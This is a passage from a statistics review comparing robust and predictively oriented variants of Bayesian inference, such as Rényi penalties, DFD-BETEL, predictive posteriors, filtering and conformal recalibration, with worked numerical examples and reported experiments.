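Choosing log loss, the KL divergence and the family of all distributions gives Bayes' rule. Restricting the family to independent normals gives mean-field variational inference. Knoblauch and colleagues treat the result as a posterior in its own right, because for a large network the mean-field family rarely contains a good approximation to the exact posterior.

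They argue that each choice has a separate role. The loss determines which parameter value the posterior approaches as data accumulate, so only the loss can protect against a wrong likelihood. The divergence determines the uncertainty and the influence of the prior. The learning rate belongs with the divergence, because multiplying the loss by w has the same effect as dividing the divergence by w. With limited data the roles partly overlap, since changing the divergence also moves the posterior's centre.

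Many other variational methods keep the exact posterior as their target and change only how they measure the distance to it. Knoblauch and colleagues show how this can go wrong, using 100 observations from an equal mixture of two normal distributions with unknown means. Swapping the two means leaves the likelihood unchanged, so the exact posterior has two peaks. A normal approximation that minimised a Rényi divergence from this posterior was centred between the peaks, at a parameter value that fitted the data worse than any nearby value. When the Rényi divergence was instead used to penalise departure from the prior, the approximation was centred on one of the peaks.

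### How a Rényi penalty changes the prior's influence

The Rényi divergence, in the form that Knoblauch and colleagues use, is

D_α(Q, prior) = log[ ∫ q(θ)^α p(θ)^(1−α) dθ ] / (α(α − 1)).

It approaches the KL divergence as α approaches 1. Suppose the prior is normal with mean 0 and variance v₀, and the posterior is normal with mean m and variance v. The part of the penalty that depends on m is then

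m²/(2v₀) for KL,

m²/(2[αv₀ + (1 − α)v]) for Rényi.

Under KL, widening the posterior does not reduce this penalty. With α below 1, widening reduces it, so a posterior that the data pull far from the prior also becomes wider. With α above 1, widening increases the penalty, so the posterior becomes narrower.

Take the earlier prior with mean 0 and variance 0.25, and suppose five observations with noise variance 1 average exactly 2, the true mean. If the posterior must be normal, the results are as follows.

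| Penalty | Centre | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| KL (Bayes' rule) | 1.11 | 0.46 to 1.76 |
| KL with w = ½ | 0.77 | 0.00 to 1.54 |
| KL with w = 2 | 1.43 | 0.90 to 1.95 |
| Rényi, α = 0.5 | 1.29 | −0.06 to 2.64 |
| Rényi, α = 2 | 1.40 | 1.04 to 1.76 |

Only the Rényi penalty with α = 0.5 gives an interval that contains the true mean. Lowering w widens the interval but moves it towards the bad prior, while raising w moves it away from the prior but narrows it. When the prior is right, choosing α = 0.5 does little harm. If the five observations average 0, for example, the interval extends 0.70 on either side instead of 0.65.

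However, a Rényi penalty does not correct a bad prior on weights that the data do not inform. Suppose the loss does not depend on a certain weight, such as one attached to a black border pixel. If the weights are independent under both prior and posterior, the total penalty is the sum of the penalties for the individual weights, and the penalty for this weight is smallest when its posterior equals its prior, whatever the value of α. A Rényi penalty therefore helps when the data contradict the prior, but priors in overparameterised networks do lasting damage where the data provide no information.

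### Experiments with mixtures and networks

Knoblauch and colleagues tested the penalty on a normal mixture model with 50 observations, in several dimensions, with a good prior and with a bad one. They compared the average error of the estimated parameters with the posterior's standard deviation. Under the bad prior, the KL penalty gave misleading uncertainty, while the Rényi penalty with α = 0.5 gave reasonable uncertainty under both priors. So the idea can work, although comparing errors with standard deviations is a weaker test than measuring coverage over many datasets.

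In their 2019 experiments with Bayesian neural networks, α = 0.5, the setting that had worked in the mixture model, did worst on every dataset. Values of α above 1 improved both the squared error and the log loss compared with ordinary variational inference, but beyond a certain point larger values made both worse. The networks had one layer of 50 ReLU units, independent normal priors and a mean-field posterior. The researchers used regression datasets from the UCI repository, including Boston house prices, with 50 random splits into 90% training and 10% test data.

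Knoblauch and colleagues attribute this to the poor prior and the flexible likelihood. Setting α above 1 brings the posterior closer to a single well-fitting network, which already predicts fairly well. Odgers and colleagues prove that mean-field inference in linear regression overstates the uncertainty at familiar inputs, and random splits produce mostly familiar test inputs. If the same holds for neural networks, α = 0.5 would make that error worse by widening the posterior, while α above 1 would partly correct it. The gains may therefore have come from offsetting a poor approximation, much as cooling does. The experiments did not measure coverage or test shifted inputs, where a narrower posterior could do harm.

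In the same experiments, wide uncertainty about the weights did not always produce wide forecasts. Some of the competing methods, which approximate the exact posterior under a different divergence, had wider weight distributions than ordinary variational inference but usually much narrower forecasts. These methods also fitted the noise variance by minimising the divergence. Because the exact posterior depends on the noise variance, the divergence could be reduced by picking a value that made the posterior easier to approximate, and the fitted values were extremely small. With a Rényi penalty on departures from the prior, the forecasts widened and narrowed along with the weight distribution.

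For deep Gaussian processes, which stack Gaussian processes in layers, Knoblauch and colleagues instead changed the loss, using the γ-divergence, a close relative of the β-divergence, with exponents of 0.01 and 0.05. Both exponents improved squared error and log loss on the UCI datasets, and the smaller one generally did at least as well. Adding layers tended to improve results when training with the robust loss and worsen them when training with log loss. When estimating a normal mean, an exponent of 0.01 leaves a point five standard deviations away with 88% of its influence, so suppressing ordinary outliers is unlikely to explain the whole gain. Knoblauch and colleagues suspect that the robust loss reduced the influence of uninformative parts of the hidden layers.

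### Objections to robust updating

A Rényi penalty lacks the coherence of the KL penalty, so the result can depend on whether the data are processed together or in batches. Suppose ten observations average 2 in the example above, with α = 0.5. Updating on all ten at once gives an interval from 0.29 to 2.76, while updating on two successive batches of five, each averaging 2, gives 0.86 to 2.61. Knoblauch and colleagues reply that the demand for coherence assumes the right prior and unlimited computation, and that they developed their method because analysts have neither. This answer is reasonable for a network trained once on a fixed dataset. It is less satisfactory when data arrive over time, because two analysts with the same data and prior can reach different conclusions by batching the data differently, with no basis in the method for preferring either.

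A second objection is that b and α are extra numbers to choose, and Knoblauch and colleagues acknowledge that they have only rules of thumb for choosing them. Minimising the objective over the exponent fails, because different exponents put the loss on different scales, and the minimum tends to lie at log loss or at a loss that disregards nearly all the data. The form of the divergence matters too. The α-divergence uses the same integral as the Rényi divergence but without the logarithm. In a linear regression with 25 observations, a penalty based on it with α = 0.5 gave a posterior concentrated almost at a single point. That penalty can never exceed 4, so it does little to stop the posterior from collapsing.

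The exponent b is easier to elicit than α. An expert could say how many standard deviations out an observation should be before it loses half its influence. If the answer is r, then b = 1.39/r², or about 0.06 for r = 5. Nobody has a comparable question for α, and the mixture and network experiments favoured values of α on opposite sides of 1.

The third objection is that robust intervals still depend on w. With b = 0.5, the right w for a normal mean is 2.4 if the model's variance is correct and 0.85 if the true variance is four times as large. Units also affect the β-loss, but in the opposite direction from the absolute loss. Recording waiting times in seconds instead of minutes divides the β-loss by √60, so each patient counts about an eighth as much.

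Wang, Pati and Bhattacharya (2026), in *Calibration-Free Robust Bayesian Inference for Discrete Unnormalized Models*, measured this sensitivity for another robust loss, the discrete Fisher divergence, which compares the probabilities of neighbouring outcomes. They simulated 10-by-10 grids in which each site had one of three states. The simulation favoured one state, but the fitted model had no term for this. They set w by a bootstrap method, then multiplied it by different factors. With 150 grids per dataset, nominal 95% intervals had 94.8% coverage at the calibrated w, 99.8% at a quarter of it and 67.8% at four times it.

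Their alternative, DFD-BETEL, does not use w. At the parameter value that minimises the expected loss, the gradient of the loss averages to zero. For each candidate θ, the method therefore chooses observation weights that are as close to equal as possible while making the weighted average gradient zero. The product of these weights replaces the likelihood. Multiplying the loss by a constant scales every gradient equally and leaves the weights unchanged, so there is no scale to calibrate. In large samples, the posterior has the sandwich covariance.

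In the grid experiment, DFD-BETEL had close to 95% coverage at every sample size. But when the data came from a correctly specified model of two related counts, with 1,000 observations, its mean squared error for the first parameter was 34% larger than with a likelihood-based method.

Correct coverage is useful only if the intervals target the quantity the analyst wants. Wang and colleagues give an example in which counts follow a geometric distribution with mean 1 and the analyst fits a Poisson model. Under log loss, the estimate converges on 1, the correct mean, but the 95% intervals have 83% coverage. The estimate under the Fisher loss converges on 1.5. DFD-BETEL gives intervals with 95% coverage of 1.5, so they don't help an analyst who wants the mean count.

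The method cannot handle all the weights of an overparameterised network. Each observation contributes a gradient with one entry per weight, and zero must lie strictly inside the region that these gradients enclose. With p weights, enclosing a region takes at least p + 1 observations, so with fewer the substitute likelihood is zero everywhere. Even in small models, the method, like Müller's correction, corrects intervals for parameters but not forecasts.

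## Fitting the averaged prediction instead of the best single parameter

Even with a different loss, learning rate or penalty, the posterior normally concentrates on one parameter value as data accumulate, because these methods score each parameter value separately and then average the scores. In 2025, McLatchie and colleagues proposed predictively oriented posteriors, which score the averaged forecast instead.

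### Two orders of averaging

With log loss and learning rate w, Bayes and generalised Bayes choose the distribution Q over parameters that minimises

w Σ E_Q[−log p(yᵢ | θ)] + KL(Q, prior).

The predictively oriented posterior minimises

w Σ −log E_Q[p(yᵢ | θ)] + KL(Q, prior).

The two sums differ only in the order of the logarithm and the average. The first is lowest when Q puts all its probability on the best single parameter value. The second can be lower when Q is spread over several values, because different values can fit different observations. A more general version replaces the log loss with any proper scoring rule.

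In the running example, the assumed variance is 1 and the true variance is 4. Suppose Q is normal with mean μ, the true mean, and variance v. In the units used earlier, averaging the separate losses gives an expected loss per observation of 4 + v, while scoring the averaged forecast gives log(1 + v) + 4/(1 + v).

| Variance v of Q | Average of the separate losses | Loss of the averaged forecast |
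|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 1 | 5.00 | 2.69 |
| 3 | 7.00 | 2.39 |
| 8 | 12.00 | 2.64 |

The first loss is lowest at v = 0 and the second at v = 3. No other shape of Q does better, because the forecast adds noise of variance 1 to a draw from Q, and only a normal Q with variance 3 makes the result match the data exactly. As data accumulate, the predictively oriented posterior approaches N(θ*, 3), where θ* = μ is the KL-closest parameter. The forecast has variance 3 + 1 = 4, and its 95% intervals contain 95% of new observations instead of 67%. This requires a proper prior, because the penalty is undefined under a flat one.

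Earlier, raising the temperature to 3n + 4 gave nearly the same distribution, but computing that temperature required knowing the true variance. Fitting the averaged prediction determines the spread from the data.

### When averaging helps

Averaging over θ can only increase a forecast's spread. If the true variance is ¼ instead of 4, the best Q is a single point, the forecast keeps its variance of 1, and its 95% intervals contain 99.99% of new observations. The method can therefore correct this model's overconfidence but not its underconfidence, which is the problem more often suspected in image classification.

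McLatchie and colleagues call misspecification trivial if no average of the models beats the best single one. They speak of convex recovery if some average reproduces the true distribution exactly, as in the running example. For independent observations and w of order 1/√n, ignoring logarithms, they compare their forecasts with those of generalised Bayes under the same scoring rule:

- If the model is correct, the expected error is larger by at most an amount that vanishes as n grows, typically of order log n/√n.
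- If some average beats the best single model, the expected error is strictly smaller once n is large enough. The advantage approaches the gap between the best single model and the best average, which is 0.81 in the running example.
- If convex recovery holds, the expected error goes to zero.

These results require a convex scoring rule and a prior with enough probability near the best parameters. The average score on the training data must also be close to the expected score for every Q at once. Log loss has no upper limit, so for log loss this last condition holds only under further restrictions.

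The calibration results are narrower. The coverage of a 95% prediction region approaches 95% under convex recovery with log loss. Without convex recovery, some error remains however much data there is. The proof that Q itself converges also assumes convex recovery, although the experiments suggest that Q converges under broader conditions.

The theorems concern draws from a single distribution, not outcomes that depend on inputs. This limitation matters when a straight line is fitted to a curve. Averaging over lines can widen the intervals until they contain most of the data, but the centre of the forecast is still wrong at most inputs. Correct overall coverage can therefore hide intervals that are too wide at some inputs and too narrow at others.

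The choice of scoring rule matters when there are outliers. If 97% of observations are standard normal and 3% are normal around 10, log loss leads to a Q with 97% of its probability at 0 and 3% at 10. The forecast then predicts further outliers, which is right only if they recur. McLatchie and colleagues expect that Q would be largely unaffected by the outliers under a robust score, such as the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares smoothed versions of two distributions.

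Masegosa (2020) and Morningstar and colleagues (2022) had already proposed objectives of this kind, but only for log loss. Both approximated the loss of the averaged forecast as well as the distribution Q. McLatchie and colleagues argue that these two approximations make the forecasts worse. Their own guarantees do not cover these approximations.

### Computing the distribution

The Bayesian posterior has an explicit density, up to a constant, but the predictively oriented one does not, because the right probability for one parameter value depends on the rest of Q. McLatchie and colleagues therefore represent Q by a group of parameter values, called particles, which move together. This is mean-field Langevin dynamics, and with log loss each step is

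θⱼ ← θⱼ + h [∇log p(θⱼ) + w Σ rᵢⱼ ∇log p(yᵢ | θⱼ)] + √(2h) ε,

where h is a step size, ε is standard normal noise, and rᵢⱼ is the probability that particle j gives to observation i, divided by the group's average probability for it. Setting every rᵢⱼ to 1 would give an ordinary sampler for the Bayesian posterior.

For example, take the normal model with unit variance, observations at −2 and 2, and particles at −1 and 1. In the ordinary sampler, the particle at 1 is pulled towards the observation at 2 with strength 1 and towards the one at −2 with strength 3, so it moves towards the middle. The predictively oriented sampler multiplies these pulls by the ratios, which are 1.96 for the observation at 2 and 0.036 for the one at −2. The pulls become 1.96 and 0.11, so the particle moves outwards. Each particle moves mostly towards the observations that the other particles fit badly.

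The method is exact only in the limit of many particles, small steps and a long run. Its tests used between 16 and 256 particles, and the step size needed careful tuning. In *Gibbs representations of predictively oriented posteriors*, McLatchie, Sharrock and colleagues (2026) remove the need for small steps. They show that m particles settle into a joint distribution with an explicit density, proportional to

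∏ⱼ p(θⱼ) × ∏ᵢ [(1/m) Σⱼ p(yᵢ | θⱼ)]^(mw).

Standard samplers, with their usual convergence checks, can draw from this density. For a fixed dataset, the KL divergence between a single particle's distribution and the exact one shrinks in proportion to 1/m, given a moment condition for log loss.

If mw is a whole number, a faster sampler can assign mw copies of each observation to the particles at random, favouring those that predict the observation well, and then update all the particles in parallel. McLatchie and colleagues tried it on crime counts from 85 regions of France in the 1830s, using a model with nine parameters. With 256 particles, the fast sampler took about two minutes to produce 4,000 draws, while Hamiltonian Monte Carlo took about four hours. With 16 particles, it took about as long as ordinary Bayesian inference, and its forecasts for held-out regions were already significantly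 better.

### Tests on physical models

In the largest test of coverage, McLatchie and colleagues predicted the redshifts of about 78,000 galaxies and quasars from their brightness and colours, using a linear regression with 21 parameters and normal noise. Redshifts have a long upper tail that this model cannot represent. Across ten rounds of cross-validation, the Bayesian intervals were systematically too narrow at nominal levels above 90%, while the predictively oriented posterior had much better coverage and a lower log loss.

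In a second test, McLatchie and colleagues (2026) fitted a simplified seven-parameter model of how calcium nuclei scatter neutrons. The Bayesian 68% interval contained only half of the observations. A generalised posterior with a robust loss was also overconfident, because the misfit was systematic rather than caused by outliers. The predictively oriented method gave a wider forecast that matched the data better. Its estimates of one parameter, the softness of the nuclear surface, also agreed better with the range physicists accept.

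White and colleagues studied models with a known structural error. In one test they simulated a contaminant moving through porous ground, measured it at 64 points, and fitted a model that left out dispersion. Standard variational inference gave confident but wrong estimates of the flow speed and the diffusion coefficient. The predictively oriented version gave intervals that included the data and less biased parameter estimates, although the diffusion coefficient was still somewhat off. Adding an approximate term for dispersion made the forecasts more informative, but standard inference remained overconfident.

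Their other test is weaker evidence. They fitted a straight line to 40 points from the curve 2xᵖ + 1, and the predictively oriented intervals widened as p increased. But they scored the joint probability of all 40 points under each line, not each point separately. With a linear model and normal noise, the curvature that a line cannot fit adds only a constant to this joint loss, so it cannot widen Q. The widening probably comes from a conflict with the prior, because at p = 2.5 the best-fitting slope is about 5.4, more than two prior standard deviations above the prior mean of 3. Scoring the points separately does make Q respond to the curvature, and at p = 2 it raised the total variance of the two parameters from 0.44 to 1.96.

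The joint loss is also hard to estimate. White and colleagues found errors of up to about 600% with 100 parameter draws, compared with 20% for the standard loss, and they needed 10,000 draws for a reliable value. The likelihood is nearly zero for most draws and very large for a few, so the average depends on those few. This is a serious obstacle if every draw requires a slow simulation.

### Tests in filtering

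Filtering means tracking a changing state, such as the position of an aircraft, from noisy measurements. The standard method, the Kalman filter, applies Bayes' rule at each step, and its uncertainty does not depend on how surprising the measurements are. In *Predictively-Oriented Kalman Filtering*, Shen, Duran-Martin and Oates (2026) replace the Bayesian loss at each step with the loss of the averaged forecast, and restrict Q to normal distributions.

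Suppose the prior for the state has mean 0 and variance 1, and the measurement noise has variance 1. After a measurement of 5, the Kalman filter has mean 2.5 and variance 0.5, while the predictively oriented filter has mean 0.96 and variance 3.2. If the measurement had been 0, the variances would have been 0.5 and 0.62. A surprising measurement therefore moves the estimate less in the predictively oriented filter than in the Kalman filter, but it increases the uncertainty, so the next measurements can move the estimate further if the state has changed.

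Shen and colleagues simulated an object moving in two dimensions for 1,000 steps, with 500 repetitions. Their predictively oriented filter had the lowest position error when the model of the motion was wrong, especially when the object manoeuvred suddenly. When the measurements contained outliers, a generalised Bayesian filter did better. In a 60-dimensional model of the atmosphere, two filters designed to reject outliers did worse than the standard nonlinear Kalman filter because they discarded measurements that showed a real change. The predictively oriented filter did better than the standard one but took 10 to 20 times as long. These tests measured the error of the estimated state, so they do not show whether the intervals were calibrated.

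### What the distribution over parameters means

In the running example, the 95% interval for θ extends 3.4 on either side of μ, even with a million observations. An analyst who wants the mean would need a separate interval, which extends only 0.004 on either side. The distribution of θ describes how much θ would have to vary between observations to reproduce the data, not what anyone should believe about a single true value.

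The data cannot distinguish θ varying with variance 3 from noise with variance 4. McLatchie and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to 5,988 golf putts and found two peaks in the distribution of the effect of distance, which they suggest could reflect two groups of golfers. A single population whose success rate does not follow a logistic curve would explain the data equally well, because each putt was scored separately and averaging predictions of a yes-or-no outcome over parameters gives another curve relating distance to success.

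There is also no simple way to update the distribution when new data arrive. Suppose two hypotheses start at 50% each. The first assigns probability 0.9 to one observation and 0.1 to the next, and the second assigns them 0.1 and 0.9. Fitting both observations together with w = 1 leaves each hypothesis at 50%, as Bayes' rule does. Fitting them one at a time moves the first hypothesis to 76% and then to 43%. The filter of Shen and colleagues works one step at a time, so its result generally differs from a joint fit.

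The prior and the learning rate still matter with limited data. In the running example, suppose 100 observations have mean 0 and variance 4, the prior is standard normal, and Q must be normal. With w = 1, the variance of Q is 2.90 and the forecast's 95% interval contains 94.7% of new observations. With w = 1/(√n log n), the order in the theorems, these figures fall to 1.67 and 89%. If the model is correct and the observations have variance 1, w = 1 gives Q a variance of 0.10, ten times the Bayesian value, but raises the forecast's coverage only to 96%.

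### Why networks are a harder case

None of these recent tests fitted the weights of a neural network. McLatchie and colleagues say that simple versions of their sampler are infeasible in high dimensions. Their proof of a strict advantage also assumes that different parameter values give different distributions, an assumption that a network's symmetries violate.

Overfitting can also hide missing variance. Suppose an overparameterised regression network assumes noise of variance 1, the true variance is 4, and some setting of the weights reproduces every training outcome exactly. That setting gives each training outcome the highest density the model allows, so no average over weights can have a lower training loss. Unless the penalty keeps Q away from such settings, nothing in the training loss indicates that the assumed variance is too small. The condition that training scores be close to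 expected scores for every Q fails here.

The new objective also does not help in directions that the data do not constrain. In the model with two weights and every training input at (1, 1), θ₁ − θ₂ keeps its prior variance of 2, as it does under Bayes' rule.

### Recalibration on held-out data

A simpler option is to leave the posterior unchanged and correct its predictions with held-out data, which reveal missing variance even if the network fits its training data perfectly.

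Temperature scaling does this for classifiers. It divides all the scores by one number before the softmax turns them into probabilities, using the number that gives the lowest log loss on held-out data. Despite the name, it does not change the temperature T of the posterior. It also keeps the ranking of the classes, so accuracy stays the same. One number can correct general overconfidence or underconfidence, but it cannot fix a classifier that is overconfident about some kinds of image and underconfident about others.

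Conformal prediction guarantees how often its intervals contain the outcome, even if the prior, the likelihood and the computation are all wrong. For a numerical outcome, one computes the forecast's absolute error on, for example, 99 held-out examples and takes the 95th smallest. The interval for a new outcome extends that far either side of the forecast. If the new example comes from the same source as the held-out ones, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so the interval contains the outcome at least 95% of the time. The guarantee holds for any sample size. In the running example, the interval would extend about 3.9 either side, which is correct, and computing it would require no particles.

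The guarantee is an average over examples, so it does not ensure 95% coverage at every input. In the earlier regression with noise variance 1 for half the inputs and 7 for the other half, a conformal interval of constant width would extend about 4.35 either side of the prediction. It would contain almost every outcome in the low-noise half and 90% in the high-noise half. Recalibrating the forecasts also adds no information about the parameters. In the running example, the Bayesian interval for the mean would still have 67% coverage.

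When the inputs shift, new examples no longer come from the same distribution as the held-out ones, and the guarantee fails. In the model with two weights, suppose the prior and likelihood are right and there is plenty of data at (1, 1). The held-out errors are then almost entirely noise, so the conformal interval extends about 1.96 either side of the forecast. At (1, −1) the outcome varies around the forecast with variance 3, and the same interval contains it only 74% of the time. The exact Bayesian interval extends 3.39 either side and has the right coverage, because the prior accounts for uncertainty that cannot be estimated from the held-out data.

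Conformal prediction can also use the Bayesian forecast's standard deviation. If each held-out error is divided by the standard deviation at its input before ranking, and the selected error is multiplied by the standard deviation at the new input, the interval at (1, −1) widens to 3.39. Coverage is still guaranteed for familiar inputs, but how much the interval widens for unfamiliar ones depends on the prior. Giving more weight to held-out examples that resemble the new inputs restores the guarantee after a shift, provided that the relative frequencies of inputs before and after it are known and the relation between inputs and outcomes is unchanged. This cannot work at (1, −1), because there are no held-out examples there.
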